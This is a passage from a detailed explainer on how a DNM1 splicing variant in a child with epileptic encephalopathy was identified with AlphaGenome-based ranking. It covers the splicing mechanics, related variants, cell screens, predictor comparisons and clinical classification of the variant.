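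4. The variant at 128,225,994 is therefore 41 letters before the exon.

The last two steps are calculated from LOVD's coordinates and are not figures from Google DeepMind or Kahn. They help explain how earlier researchers could have overlooked the variant. Its distance from its exon is twice the 20-letter limit in Karolinska's standard filter. Exome sequencing often records a few dozen letters on either side of an exon, so even an exome might have included the variant before the software filtered it out.

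The choice of transcript can hide the variant further. LOVD also lists its entries against a second DNM1 transcript, which uses the alternative exon instead of exon 10a. In that transcript, exon 10a lies within a long intron, and the patient's variant is 1,605 letters past the end of the previous exon. For the entry at letter 1,202, LOVD predicts a changed amino acid in the first transcript and no change to the protein in the second. Software that used only the second transcript would treat exon 10a as non-coding DNA, although children's brains depend on it. It is unknown whether this happened in the patient's earlier tests.

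### How the protein gains 13 amino acids

The patient's variant changes the letter 41 places before exon 10a from G to A. If the letter after it is a G, the two now form an AG that the normal sequence does not have, and the exon can start immediately after it. In the diagram, the bar marks where the exon begins:

```
position:   -41  -40     -39 to -1          exon 10a
usual:       G    G      39 letters       | letter 1,197...
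variant:     A    G    | 39 letters         letter 1,197...
```

Cells that use the new AG will start the exon early by 39 letters. This adds 39 ÷ 3 = 13 amino acids to the protein, the number that Kahn reports. The match also supports the identification of the variant, because an acceptor site that adds 39 letters here must have its A 41 places before exon 10a. The reference genome has a G there, so the only single-letter change that can create the site is G to A at this position.

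The added letters don't line up neatly with the codons, because the boundary between the exons falls inside one. Letter 1,197 is the last letter of codon 399 (3 × 399 = 1,197), and the first two letters of that codon are in the previous exon. The same calculation can be followed codon by codon:

1. The first added letter completes codon 399, in place of letter 1,197.
2. The next 36 added letters form 12 new codons.
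3. The last two added letters join with letter 1,197 to form a thirteenth.
4. Codon 400 begins at letter 1,198, as usual, and the rest of the protein keeps its normal sequence.

An added sequence whose length is divisible by three can still shorten a protein if it contains a stop codon. Three of the 64 possible codons are stop codons, so 13 random codons would contain at least one about 46% of the time. A stop among the 13 codons added here would have cut the protein to less than half its normal length of roughly 860 amino acids, but the predicted extension implies that there is none. Cells should therefore produce a nearly complete dynamin-1 with a short extra piece near the middle, which may still be able to attach to normal dynamin-1 and interfere with it.

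Counting letters shows what would happen if cells used the new AG, but not whether they use it. In most human introns, the branch point is roughly 20 to 40 letters before the exon. The new AG is at the far end of that range, so the usual branch point may come after it. The splicing machinery would then need another A further back in the intron, with the right letters around it. AlphaGenome nevertheless predicted that cells would use the new site.

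Parthasarathy and colleagues had already shown that the intronic variant in the second LOVD entry causes a severe epilepsy. That variant also changes G to A, and it is only 33 letters from the patient's. Its new AG should add six letters to exon 10a by the same rule, and LOVD lists six extra letters and two extra amino acids.

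## What was already known about this part of DNM1?

Before the Atlas came out, researchers had already linked two single-letter changes in this intron to severe epilepsy. One is the variant 33 letters away from the patient's, and the other is five letters away. The reports on them had also shown which version of dynamin-1 the brain mainly uses, and how a short insertion might disable the protein.

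### What dynamin-1 does

Nerve cells signal to each other by releasing chemicals from tiny sacs, called vesicles, at synapses, the junctions between the cells. To release its contents, a vesicle merges with the cell's outer membrane, so a busy cell would soon run out of vesicles if it could not make new ones from that membrane. Dynamin-1 does the last part of this job:

1. A patch of the outer membrane folds inwards until only a thin neck connects it to the surface.
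2. Dynamin-1 molecules join up in a spiral around the neck.
3. The molecules break down GTP, a chemical fuel, and change shape, which tightens the spiral.
4. The neck breaks, and the cell can refill the free vesicle.

Fruit flies with a faulty version of the gene run out of vesicles at their synapses. In people, a faulty version usually causes a severe illness that begins in infancy. *DNM1 encephalopathy* (von Spiczak, Helbig and colleagues, 2017) described 21 patients. None could speak, all had severe to profound intellectual disability, and 17 could not walk. Nineteen had seizures, which began at a median age of under eight months and usually resisted treatment. In 19 patients the mutation was new rather than inherited. The other two were siblings who inherited theirs from a father who had the mutation in only a small share of his cells.

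The illness varies less from patient to patient than many genetic epilepsies do. *DNM1-related disorder is characterized by recurrent variants and phenotypic homogeneity* (Harrison, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger group of 95 patients whose illness was similarly consistent. This consistency helps laboratories judge whether a new DNM1 variant fits a patient's illness.

### Why one faulty copy is enough

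Most patients have one altered copy of DNM1 and one normal copy. If the altered copy produced no protein, they would still have about half the usual amount of dynamin-1, which appears to be enough. In *Loss-of-function variants in DNM1*, Yigit, Sheffer and colleagues (2021) found that variants that abolish the protein's function cause an epileptic encephalopathy only when both copies of the gene carry them.

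The altered copy must therefore do active harm. The faulty protein joins the normal protein and stops it from working, which geneticists call a dominant-negative effect. If dynamin-1 molecules assemble at random in groups of four, and one faulty molecule spoils a group, then a cell with half of its dynamin-1 faulty would have only 1 working group in 16 (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). It would lose about 94% of its dynamin-1 activity instead of half. Even if only a quarter of the molecules were faulty, just 32% of the groups would work. A false splice site could therefore do serious damage even if the cell used it only part of the time.

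A mouse strain called fitful has a single changed amino acid in the part of dynamin-1 that exon 10a encodes. Mice with one copy of this variant develop seizures at two to three months of age, and mice with two copies have seizures and die. Mice that lack exon 10a survive and show no obvious behavioural abnormalities, so in mice this change to the exon is more harmful than losing the exon entirely.

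It therefore matters that the patient's variant adds 39 letters, a multiple of three. If it added 38 or 40, the affected RNA would probably yield no working protein, and judging by the evidence from Yigit and colleagues, a child with one such copy would probably not have had this illness. AlphaGenome's splicing score could still be just as high.

### Exons 10a and 10b

The alternative to exon 10a is called exon 10b. *A deep intronic variant in DNM1* (Harms, Weiss and colleagues, 2023) reports that each exon encodes 46 amino acids in the middle of the protein, and that the two versions differ at 11 of them. Despite its name, exon 10b comes first along the gene. It begins 1,784 letters before exon 10a, judging by the position that LOVD's *Variant #0000904737* (2022) gives for a variant in exon 10b.

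For years, geneticists described DNM1 variants using a standard transcript that contains exon 10b. This seldom caused problems, because nearly all the known harmful variants were in exons shared by every version of the gene. But the standard transcript represents the brain poorly, because most DNM1 transcripts there contain exon 10a instead. Parthasarathy and colleagues sequenced RNA from 39 samples of children's brain tissue. In the cortex, the version with exon 10a was 5.7 times as abundant as the version with exon 10b, or about 85% of the total.

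The two versions of the protein also seem to do different jobs. In mice, the 10b version is abundant before and shortly after birth, while the 10a version increases as synapses mature. The 10a version gathers at the cell's outer membrane, where vesicles form, while the 10b version is found mostly at the Golgi apparatus, which sorts proteins inside the cell. Extra 10a protein prevents seizures in fitful mice, but extra 10b protein does not. The 10b version therefore probably cannot make up for faulty 10a protein in a patient.

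In the standard transcript, a change eight letters before exon 10a looks deep intronic, as the patient's variant does. It appears to be 1,638 letters from the nearest exon, in an intron of 9,631 letters.

The naming system can also make such variants hard to find. Geneticists would write this one as c.1197-8G>A, meaning a G changes to an A eight letters before letter 1,197 of the coding sequence. But exon 10b also begins at letter 1,197 in its own transcript. For example, the entry *9-128224244-C-G* on the variant website GeneBe uses the name c.1197-7C>G for a change next to exon 10b. Anyone who reads "c.1197-8G>A" without checking the transcript could look in the wrong place, 1,784 letters away. The same variant is named c.1335+1638G>A on the standard transcript, so a search for one name can miss reports that use the other.

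### The first variant: two extra amino acids

Harms and colleagues trace c.1197-8G>A to a 2018 study of people with intellectual disability. In 2020, Sahly and colleagues reported it in a patient with severe DNM1 encephalopathy and dysmyelination, meaning the fatty insulation around nerve fibres had not formed properly. They already described the variant as "recurrent" in the title of their report.

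A year later, *DNM1-Related Disorders* (Ruggiero, Lusk and colleagues, 2021) described three people with the variant. All had infantile spasms, severe developmental delay, weak muscle tone and visual impairment, so their illness closely resembled the known DNM1 disorder. But the researchers could not explain how a splicing variant in what they considered an alternative transcript could have the same effect as a faulty protein.

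Parthasarathy and colleagues, a team that included Ruggiero, largely solved this puzzle in 2022. They showed that the brain mainly uses exon 10a and described eight people in whom c.1197-8G>A had arisen as a new mutation. Eight people with the same rare illness are very unlikely to share a new mutation by chance. A child has about 50 new SNVs out of 9 billion possible ones, so any particular SNV should arise in roughly one child in 180 million. Some letters mutate much more often than others, but not nearly often enough to explain eight such cases.

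To see what the variant does, the researchers used a minigene, a small artificial gene containing the relevant piece of DNM1. They put it into cells and examined the resulting RNA. The cells started exon 10a six letters early, which adds two amino acids to the protein. A computer model of the protein's structure suggested that the extra amino acids would interfere with how dynamin-1 molecules work together.

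The team also examined brain tissue from a patient who had died. It contained enlarged vesicles still stuck to the outer membrane, as expected if dynamin-1 could not cut them free, though this was only one patient.

The same study included three people with a changed amino acid in exon 10a or 10b. The two with changes in exon 10a were severely ill, while the one with a change in exon 10b had a much milder condition, according to the team's conference abstract, *De novo Variants Affecting DNM1 Exon 10a* (2022). Because only one patient had a change in exon 10b, the difference in severity could be due to the particular amino acid change rather than the exon, but it is consistent with the RNA measurements and the mouse experiments.

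Laboratories had already begun to treat c.1197-8G>A as a cause of disease. ClinVar has two submissions that classify it as pathogenic, last evaluated in August 2022, according to NCBI's record *NM_004408.4(DNM1):c.1335+1638G>A AND not provided*. (NCBI is the US government centre that runs ClinVar.)

### The second variant: fifteen extra amino acids

The 2023 report by Harms and colleagues in *Neurogenetics* is the closest precedent for the Atlas case. Their patient was a two-year-old boy who had his first long seizure at about six weeks of age. He later had more than 100 seizures a day, and at two he could not hold up his head.

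The researchers sequenced the exomes of the boy and both parents. They found three new mutations, one of them a change from C to G 46 letters before exon 10a. The exome sequencing happened to cover enough of the intron to detect it. Because comparison with the parents' DNA left only three variants, the team didn't need a score that could rank millions. Four splicing programs all predicted that the change would create a new acceptor site.

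The team then tested RNA from the boy's skin cells with PCR, a method that copies the stretch between two chosen points. Skin cells mostly use exon 10b, which caused the same problem as the blood test in the Atlas case. When the starting points were in exons 9 and 11, PCR produced only the normal 10b version, and the boy's result looked the same as healthy people's. The researchers then moved one starting point into exon 10a, so that PCR would copy only the rare transcripts containing it. This time the boy's cells gave two products, one with the normal length of 168 letters and one that was longer. Sequencing showed that the longer one contained 45 extra letters from the intron.

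So a test that targets a specific exon can detect a splicing error even in a tissue that barely uses that exon. Such a test might have helped with the Broad Institute's patient, whose blood RNA analysis was inconclusive. Google DeepMind does not say whether anyone tried one.

Harms and colleagues also found a different change at the same position in gnomAD, a database of variant frequencies, where one of about 152,000 genome copies had a T instead of the usual C. A change to T cannot create an AG, so it should not produce this splice site. A laboratory therefore has to consider the exact letter change as well as the position.

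### How the three variants compare

LOVD's *Variant #0000908423* (2022) gives the position of the variant that Harms and colleagues found. By LOVD's coordinates, the Atlas variant is c.1197-41G>A, five letters closer to the exon.

| Variant | Name on the standard transcript | Position on chromosome 9 (hg38) | Letters added | Amino acids added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c.1197-8G>A | c.1335+1638G>A | 128,226,027 | 6 | 2 |
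| c.1197-41G>A (Atlas) | c.1335+1605G>A | 128,225,994 | 39 | 13 |
| c.1197-46C>G | c.1335+1600C>G | 128,225,989 | 45 | 15 |

All three variants create a new AG and add a multiple of three letters just before exon 10a. Experiments that predate the Atlas showed how many letters the first and third add. For the Atlas variant, the number follows from AlphaGenome's prediction and the position of the new AG.

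LOVD also lists the 15 amino acids that c.1197-46C>G adds, which can be used to check the prediction for the Atlas variant. The third is glycine, which is encoded by the letters 41, 40 and 39 places before the exon. Every glycine codon begins with GG, so the normal sequence must have a G at both −41 and −40. Changing the G at −41 to A therefore creates an AG.

The list also reveals nearly all of the extra protein sequence in the Atlas case. The two added stretches differ in length by six letters, a multiple of three, so the cell reads the letters they share in the same groups of three. In the diagram below, each letter is one amino acid, and the question mark is one that the list does not determine:

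```
normal protein:   I                               R T
c.1197-8G>A:      I                           R C R T
c.1197-41G>A:     I     ? C S S S C P H L L P G C R T
c.1197-46C>G:     I S H G C S S S C P H L L P G C R T
```

Twelve of the 13 amino acids that the Atlas variant should add therefore match the last 12 in the 2023 case. As the predicted extension implied, none of the added codons is a stop codon.

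The insertion's location also suggests that it is harmful. All three variants add amino acids between positions 398 and 400, in the part of dynamin-1 that holds dynamin molecules together. Von Spiczak and colleagues had described a patient with a changed amino acid at position 397, and studies of the rat protein indicate that this change disrupts assembly. Harms and colleagues concluded that any insertion between positions 398 and 400 would probably have a dominant-negative effect. They based this on the protein's structure and known mutations, and did not test the longer protein.

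### What was new in the Atlas case

No earlier publication appears to describe c.1197-41G>A. It is also missing from ClinVar Miner's *List of variants in gene DNM1 reported as likely pathogenic for electroclinical syndrome*, which does include c.1197-8G>A under its standard name. That is only weak evidence that the variant was unreported, because the list covers one class of variant and one group of conditions. A laboratory may have seen the variant without publishing it, or entered it in ClinVar under another class or condition.

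The variant was therefore probably new, but researchers had already published almost everything needed to interpret it. They knew the gene, the illness, the importance of exon 10a and how a small insertion could cause disease. They also knew of a false splice site six letters from the predicted one. A specialist who had read the 2023 report and then saw c.1197-41G>A in a child with epileptic encephalopathy would have suspected it immediately.

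The hard part was finding the variant. A laboratory that switched to the exon 10a transcript but kept Karolinska's limit of 20 letters would find c.1197-8G>A but miss the other two. AVI has no such limit. It also has no access to the DNM1 literature or ClinVar's classifications, so its ranking did not rely on evidence that similar variants cause disease. Finding the variant was the Atlas's main contribution, though an older splicing program might have found it too.

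The earlier research was more important for the next step, linking the longer protein to an illness. Neither AlphaGenome nor AlphaMissense predicts what 13 extra amino acids would do to dynamin-1. The evidence that such an insertion can cause a severe epilepsy comes from the patients, brain tissue and RNA tests in the 2022 and 2023 reports. In its announcement, Google DeepMind mentions only that DNM1 is strongly linked to epileptic encephalopathy, not how closely this variant resembles two that researchers had already explained.

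## What did the laboratory tests show, and do they prove that the variant caused the illness?

In engineered cell lines, the patient's variant created the false splice site that AlphaGenome had predicted. This doesn't by itself prove that the variant caused the illness, because the experiments didn't measure splicing in the patient's brain, and neither Google DeepMind nor Switzerland Omics describes a test of the longer protein. The conclusion that the variant was the cause depends partly on evidence from other patients.

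### How the screen worked

Switzerland Omics reports that the researchers mutated 265 positions in DNM1 and tested 796 variants in five cell lines. Each position has three possible SNVs, or 795 in total, so the screen almost certainly covered all of them. If the 265 positions included all of exon 10a, which is about 140 letters long, the other 125 or so were in the surrounding introns. That is probably enough to include the two variants that researchers had already linked to severe epilepsy.

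Researchers can run such a screen by editing the cells' own copies of DNM1, or by giving the cells minigenes like the one that Parthasarathy and colleagues used to test c.1197-8G>A. Google DeepMind's announcement and Switzerland Omics do not say which method the team used. Minigenes seem more likely, because they make it practical to test hundreds of variants in several cell lines, including lines that barely use exon 10a. A minigene screen usually works like this:

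1. A manufacturer synthesises hundreds of versions of the exon and its surroundings, each with one changed letter.
2. The researchers insert each version into a small ring of DNA, between two other exons. They add a barcode, a short sequence that identifies the version.
3. They put the mixture into cells, which copy the minigenes into RNA and splice it.
4. They extract the RNA and sequence it. In each read, the barcode identifies the variant, and the point where two exons meet shows which splice site the cell used.
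5. For each variant, they calculate the fraction of reads that come from each splice site.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 reads with one variant's barcode start at a false splice site, compared with 5 of 1,000 for the unchanged sequence. The variant has then raised the use of that site from 0.5% to 60%. Since the minigenes are otherwise identical, the changed letter must have caused the increase.

A minigene avoids the problem with the patient's blood test because it has its own switch for starting RNA production. The cells therefore make plenty of the relevant RNA whether or not they normally use the exon.

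### What the screen found

According to Google DeepMind, the screens confirmed the prediction for the patient's variant and found nearby variants with similar effects. The announcement does not give the number or positions of those variants, or how often cells used the false site. Switzerland Omics reports only how well the predictions matched the measurements overall.

The size of the effect matters a great deal in DNM1, because faulty dynamin-1 interferes with the normal protein. The table extends the earlier calculation, in which one faulty molecule spoils a group of four, and assumes that both copies of the gene are equally active:

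| Use of the false site in RNA from the altered copy | Faulty share of all dynamin-1 | Groups that still work |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 81% |
| 50% | 25% | 32% |
| 100% | 50% | 6% |

A screen could confirm the prediction by detecting any of these effects. But a cell with 81% of its groups intact might work normally, since people with only half the usual amount of dynamin-1 appear to be healthy.

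Comparing the five cell lines would also help predict whether neurons use the false site, but neither Google DeepMind nor Switzerland Omics does this. If all five lines used the site to a similar extent, the effect would probably depend on the basic splicing machinery that every cell has, and neurons would likely show it too. If the lines varied widely, it would be much harder to predict what happens in neurons.

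It is possible to work out what some neighbouring changes would do if cells used the splice sites they create. The 15 amino acids that LOVD lists for c.1197-46C>G reveal part of the DNA sequence. The second is histidine, whose codons are CAC and CAT, so the letter 43 places before exon 10a is an A and the next is a C or T. The fourth is cysteine, whose codons are TGC and TGT, so the letters at −38 and −37 are T and G. Together with the two Gs at −41 and −40, this gives at least four single-letter changes that create a new AG within a few letters of each other:

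| Change | Position of the new AG | Letters added | Expected effect on the protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| −42 to G | −43 and −42 | 41 | Later codons misread |
| −42 to A | −42 and −41 | 40 | Later codons misread |
| −41 to A (the patient's variant) | −41 and −40 | 39 | 13 extra amino acids |
| −38 to A | −38 and −37 | 36 | 12 extra amino acids |

These are calculations, not results from the screen. They show why a change in splicing does not by itself prove that a variant is harmful. A test that measures how often splice sites are used could give all four variants the same result. Yet either change at −42 would probably stop the altered copy of DNM1 from producing a working protein, and a child with one such copy would probably not have this illness.

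### AlphaGenome and older splicing tools

The researchers also used the screen to test AlphaGenome and two older programs, SpliceAI and Pangolin, by comparing their predictions with the measurements. They reported the results as AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which runs from 0 to 1.

To calculate the AUPRC, researchers sort the variants from highest to lowest predicted effect and go down the list. At each variant that really changed splicing, they note the precision, which is the fraction of variants so far that did. The AUPRC is roughly the average of those precisions. For example, if a program ranks five variants and the first, second and fourth changed splicing, the precisions are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and their average is about 0.92. A program that ranked all the variants that changed splicing first would score 1.

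| Score | AUPRC on the DNM1 screen |
|---|---|
| AlphaGenome, combined splicing score | 0.943 |
| AVI, splicing attribution | 0.943 |
| SpliceAI | 0.940 |
| Pangolin | 0.939 |

All of these scores are high, but how far they are above chance depends on the share of the 796 variants that changed splicing, because a random ranking would score about the same as that share. If 10% changed splicing, a random ranking would score about 0.10.

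The AUPRC gap between AlphaGenome and SpliceAI, about 0.003, is too small to matter. If 80 of the variants changed splicing, the AUPRC would be the average of 80 precision values. Moving one of those variants from a point in the list where precision is 0.95 to one where it is 0.70 would lower the average by about the same amount (0.25 ÷ 80). On this stretch of DNA, the older tools predicted splicing about as well as AlphaGenome did.

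The researchers also screened the stretch around exon 10a because AlphaGenome had predicted a splicing error there, which should, if anything, favour AlphaGenome in the comparison. A near tie is therefore a good result for SpliceAI and Pangolin. All three programs are neural networks that learned to recognise splice sites from DNA sequence, and they may all be about as accurate as measurement error allows.

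AVI's splicing attribution did as well as the full splicing score, so compressing the splicing predictions into one input did not worsen the ranking, at least in this case.

Pangolin also made the right prediction for what is almost certainly the patient's variant. GeneBe's page for this variant, *9-128225994-G-A*, shows a Pangolin score of 0.77 out of 1 for a new splice site two letters after the variant. An exon that began there would be 39 letters longer, which matches AlphaGenome's prediction of 13 extra amino acids. Someone who ran Pangolin on the introns of the patient's epilepsy genes would therefore have had a good chance of finding the variant without the Atlas.

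AVI may still have made the DNM1 variant easier to find among the patient's other variants. GeneBe gives it an AVI score of 25, which puts it in the top 0.3% of all possible SNVs. Its score on CADD, an older general-purpose measure with the same kind of scale, is 14, which puts it in the top 4%. If the scores of a patient's 65,000 to 80,000 rare variants are distributed like those of all possible SNVs, about 200 to 250 variants would score at least as high on AVI, compared with 2,600 to 3,200 on CADD. Limiting the AVI search to the 1,567 genes on Karolinska's intellectual disability panel would leave 16 to 20 variants.

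That is a manageable list, but the variant did not score far above everything else in the genome. A team that looked only at scores of 30 or more would have missed it. To find it, someone had to look further down the ranking, or filter it by gene, and then recognise DNM1 as a good match for the illness.

### From cell lines to the patient's brain

The evidence that the variant alters splicing in engineered cells is good. AlphaGenome made the prediction before the experiment, the experiment measured the predicted quantity directly, and an independent program predicted the same site. Switzerland Omics considers this kind of test the strongest evidence for a model that predicts molecular effects from DNA. But the tests don't show that the variant alters splicing in the patient's brain, and even showing that wouldn't prove that it caused the illness.

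It is less certain how the variant affects splicing in the brain. Neurons make proteins that regulate splicing and that many other cells lack, and these could make neurons use the false site more or less often than a cell line does. Gayoso and colleagues describe other limits of laboratory methods in their paper on AlphaGenome 2. Large screens with artificial genes test DNA outside its normal packaging in the cell, and editing a cell's own DNA works only for some parts of the genome and some cell types.

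In the real DNM1 gene, cells use either exon 10a or exon 10b. A minigene built around exon 10a would probably leave out exon 10b, because 1,645 letters of intron separate the two. If the variant made exon 10a harder to use, neurons might switch partly to exon 10b and produce less of the faulty protein than expected from the screen.

The same error is still likely in the brain, because most DNM1 RNA there contains exon 10a and the splicing machinery that recognises an AG is largely the same in every cell. The variant eight letters before the exon is also a precedent. It created a false splice site in a minigene, and a patient's brain tissue showed the expected fault in vesicle recycling.

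Researchers could test the patient's own cells without taking brain tissue, for example with the PCR test for exon 10a that Harms and colleagues used. With more work, they could reprogram some of the patient's skin or blood cells and grow them into neurons, which would use both DNM1 exons and carry the patient's other variants. Kahn and Google DeepMind do not mention either test.

### From a splicing error to an illness

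The longer protein could explain the illness only if the patient's neurons make it and it is harmful. The evidence that it is harmful is strong but indirect. Twelve of the 13 extra amino acids should be the same as in the boy whom Harms and colleagues described, but they did not test whether cells with the longer protein could still recycle vesicles.

Neither Kahn nor Google DeepMind says whether the variant was new in the patient or inherited from a parent. The case that it caused the illness would be much stronger if neither parent carried it. If a healthy parent carried it in every cell, it would be very unlikely to be the cause, because one altered copy should be enough to make a person severely ill.

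Showing that the variant is new would not by itself prove that it caused the illness, because everyone has some new mutations. About 50 of a child's SNVs are new. If these are distributed like all possible SNVs, one child in six would by chance have a new SNV with an AVI of at least 25, and about one in 80 would have one in the 1,567 genes on Karolinska's panel. A team that examined 80 unsolved cases should therefore expect about one such coincidence. A coincidence in DNM1, at a site where similar changes cause the same illness, would be far less likely.

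Another variant in the patient's genome could in principle be responsible, since 16 to 20 variants in relevant genes score as high as this one. The patient's symptoms help to identify the cause because DNM1 disease has fairly consistent symptoms across patients, but the published accounts do not describe this patient's in enough detail for an outsider to judge whether they match.

### How clinical geneticists weigh the evidence

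Clinical laboratories turn such mixed evidence into a classification using rules that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) published in 2015. The rules list 16 kinds of evidence that a variant is harmful and 12 that it is harmless, and give each a strength. Many laboratories now convert these strengths into points: 1 for supporting evidence, 2 for moderate, 4 for strong and 8 for very strong. Evidence that a variant is harmless counts as negative points.

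| Total points | Class |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | Pathogenic |
| 6 to 9 | Likely pathogenic |
| 0 to 5 | Uncertain significance |
| −6 to −1 | Likely benign |
| −7 or less | Benign |

The points come from a statistical model that begins with a 10% probability that a variant is harmful, or odds of 1 to 9. Each point multiplies the odds by about 2.08. Six points multiply them by about 81, giving odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% probability. Ten points bring the probability above 99%. A variant classified as "likely pathogenic" can therefore still have up to a 10% chance of being harmless.

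The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), a US programme that sets standards for classifying variants, recommends giving a splicing prediction 1 point if the SpliceAI score is 0.2 or more. A prediction from AlphaGenome should not count for much more, especially as Google DeepMind states that the model has not been validated or approved for clinical use. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Cardiovascular Genetics* recommends using predictions about non-coding variants to choose which ones to study further, not to establish that they cause disease.

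ClinGen judges a laboratory test by how well it separates variants that doctors already know to be harmful from those they know to be harmless. Without a detailed statistical analysis, researchers need at least 11 such known variants for the result to count as moderate evidence. Testing 796 variants does not automatically meet this requirement, because most of them have no established clinical classification. The screen could be very reliable at identifying variants that alter splicing, yet include few known variants to help show which of those cause disease.

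ClinGen has a separate rule for RNA tests. If a disease results from the loss of a protein, a test showing that a variant prevents cells from making the normal RNA can count as very strong evidence. This rule does not fit the patient's variant, because the usual DNM1 illness comes from a faulty protein that interferes with the normal one. A laboratory therefore also needs evidence that the 13 extra amino acids make the protein harmful.

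### Why an automated classification was wrong

Without that specialist knowledge, GeneBe's software classified the variant as likely benign, with a total of −2 points. It added 2 points because the variant is absent from gnomAD, then subtracted 4 because a general-purpose program, BayesDel, rated the change as harmless. In the statistical model, −2 points corresponds to a probability of about 2.5% that the variant is harmful.

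The software had analysed the standard transcript, in which the variant appears to be 1,605 letters from the nearest exon. It also listed splicing predictions as unavailable, although the same page displays Pangolin's score of 0.77. If the software had added 1 point for that score instead of subtracting 4, the total would have been 3 points. The variant would then have been classified as of uncertain significance, which is about the strongest classification that predictions and population data alone could support.

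ClinVar also classifies the variant as being of uncertain significance. According to GeneBe, the ClinVar entry has two submissions, both with that classification and both for the epilepsy caused by DNM1. GeneBe lists no publications about the variant, but laboratories had evidently seen it. The submissions may come from one patient or two, and GeneBe's summary does not give their dates. If they came before the Atlas, someone had already noticed the variant but lacked the evidence to interpret it.

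### The change to "likely pathogenic"

Kahn reports that the variant was "reclassified as likely pathogenic" after the laboratory experiments. It was probably classified as of uncertain significance before that, judging by the ClinVar entry. Kahn does not say who reclassified it or what evidence they used. The ClinVar summary on GeneBe did not yet include the reclassification.

The new class is plausible. Here is one way a laboratory might count the evidence:

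| Evidence | Points |
|---|---|
| The variant is absent from gnomAD | 1 |
| The screen confirms a false splice site | 2 |
| The site adds amino acids where similar insertions cause the same illness | 2 |
| **Total without inheritance** | **5** |
| Both parents tested, and the variant is new | 1 to 4 |
| **Total with inheritance** | **6 to 9** |

This count includes 1 point for the variant's absence from gnomAD, as ClinGen now recommends, instead of the 2 that GeneBe gives. It includes no points for the splicing prediction, because the screen tested the same effect. ClinGen awards fewer points for a new mutation when many genes can cause the symptoms, as with epileptic encephalopathy, so 1 or 2 points is more realistic than 4.

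On this count, the variant would be likely pathogenic if it was new in the patient, but 1 point short if nobody had tested the parents. Another laboratory could reasonably give the screen more weight and reach the required 6 points without the parents' results. We therefore cannot tell from the reclassification whether the variant was new.

The two neighbouring variants provide a useful comparison:

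| Variant | Inheritance | Evidence from RNA | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| c.1197-8G>A | New in eight people | Minigene | Pathogenic |
| c.1197-46C>G | New in one boy | The boy's own RNA | Likely pathogenic |
| c.1197-41G>A (Atlas) | Not stated by Kahn or Google DeepMind | Screen in five cell lines | Likely pathogenic |

LOVD classifies c.1197-46C>G as only likely pathogenic under the ACMG rules, even though the researchers had tested both parents and found the splicing error in the boy's own cells. The Atlas variant would probably not rank higher on the evidence that Kahn and Google DeepMind describe. The main difference between the pathogenic variant and these two is that it has been found in too many patients to be a coincidence.

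For most purposes the patient already has a diagnosis, since laboratories usually act on "likely pathogenic" in the same way as "pathogenic". Moving the variant up to "pathogenic" would take more evidence, of a different kind from the screen. The easiest first step would be to test the parents, if their DNA is available, to see whether the mutation is new. A test of the longer protein could add up to 4 points if it showed that the protein blocks vesicle recycling. Together with a confirmed new mutation, that would bring the illustrative total to at least 10.

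A second, unrelated patient with the same new mutation would also help show that the variant caused the illness, and one may already have been sequenced. If the two ClinVar submissions describe different children, comparing their symptoms and testing their parents could help more than another experiment in cell lines.

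## How often does the ranking find the cause in other patients?

Google DeepMind and its collaborators also tested AVI on previously solved cases from the GREGoR Consortium. AVI ranked the known cause among the patient's top 50 candidates in 29.5% of cases, Kahn reports, compared with 12.5% for CADD, an older general-purpose score. This is the closest published test of AVI to the DNM1 case, because it measures whether someone working down the list would have reached the right variant.

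### The previously solved cases

Kahn does not say how many patients the test covered, what kinds of variants had caused their illnesses, which filters the researchers applied before ranking, or whether they tried any tools besides CADD. If both percentages are for the same group and are rounded to one decimal place, the group had at least 88 patients. With 88 patients, AVI would have succeeded for 26 and CADD for 11. AVI's percentage would then have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, but a lead of 15 patients would be unlikely to arise by chance.

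The researchers must have ranked long lists of variants. A child has only about 50 single-nucleotide variants (SNVs) that neither parent has, so if the researchers had first removed the variants each patient inherited, almost any new mutation would have ranked in the top 50 whatever its score.

If the ranking covered all of a patient's 65,000 to 80,000 rare variants, a random order would put the cause in the top 50 for fewer than one patient in a thousand, so 29.5% is very good by comparison. The top 50 is also a demanding cutoff. If a patient's rare variants have the same spread of scores as all possible SNVs, a variant needs an AVI of about 31 or 32 to reach it. The DNM1 variant, with an AVI of 25, would have counted as a failure on this test, even though the Broad team found it.

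A gene panel could bring the cause into the top 50 for some of the roughly 70% of patients whose cause ranked lower. Under the same assumptions as the earlier calculation with Karolinska's 1,567 genes, a cause that ranks 600th in the whole genome would rank about 47th on the panel. A cause that ranks 20,000th would still be far below the top 50. A laboratory would mainly want to know how many of the missed causes ranked close enough for a panel to help, and the 29.5% figure does not show this. The share of causes in the top 10, 100 and 1,000 would be much more useful.

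A true cause might rank low because AlphaGenome predicts too small an effect, or because the disease is recessive and AVI's training suits recessive diseases less well. Healthy people also carry rare variants that seriously damage genes they can manage without. None of AVI's 18 inputs directly measures how much a person needs a particular gene, so some of these harmless variants will rank above the cause.

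AVI also does not take symptoms into account. Many laboratories use programs such as Exomiser, which combine variant scores with a description of the patient's illness. In solved cases, these programs often rank the cause among the first few candidates. AVI could replace an older variant score in such a program. It is much weaker on its own, so 29.5% is not the success rate of a full search.

### Are solved cases like unsolved ones?

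Solved cases are easier than unsolved ones in one important respect, because each has a cause that the methods that solved it could detect. Some unsolved patients do not have a single-gene disease, and others have a large rearrangement or a repeated sequence that AVI does not score. If an SNV were the cause in half of the unsolved patients, and AVI ranked those variants as well as it ranked the solved ones, the cause would be in the top 50 for about 15% of these patients. Specialists would then have to recognise it among the 50, whereas the researchers in the retrospective test already knew which variant was correct.

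A different bias may have favoured CADD. Laboratories have used CADD and similar scores for years, so the variants they have found probably include a disproportionate number that CADD ranks highly. Causes that CADD ranks poorly, such as the DNM1 variant with its score of 14, are more likely to be missed. AVI's advantage over CADD could therefore be larger among unsolved patients than among solved ones, even if AVI's own success rate is lower among them.

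The meaning of the 29.5% result also depends on whether the solved cases had coding or non-coding causes. Most known causes of rare disease are in coding DNA, and if that was true here, the result is weak evidence of how well AVI ranks variants in introns. The result is more impressive and more relevant to the DNM1 patient if the researchers deliberately chose non-coding cases.

### Results by type of variant

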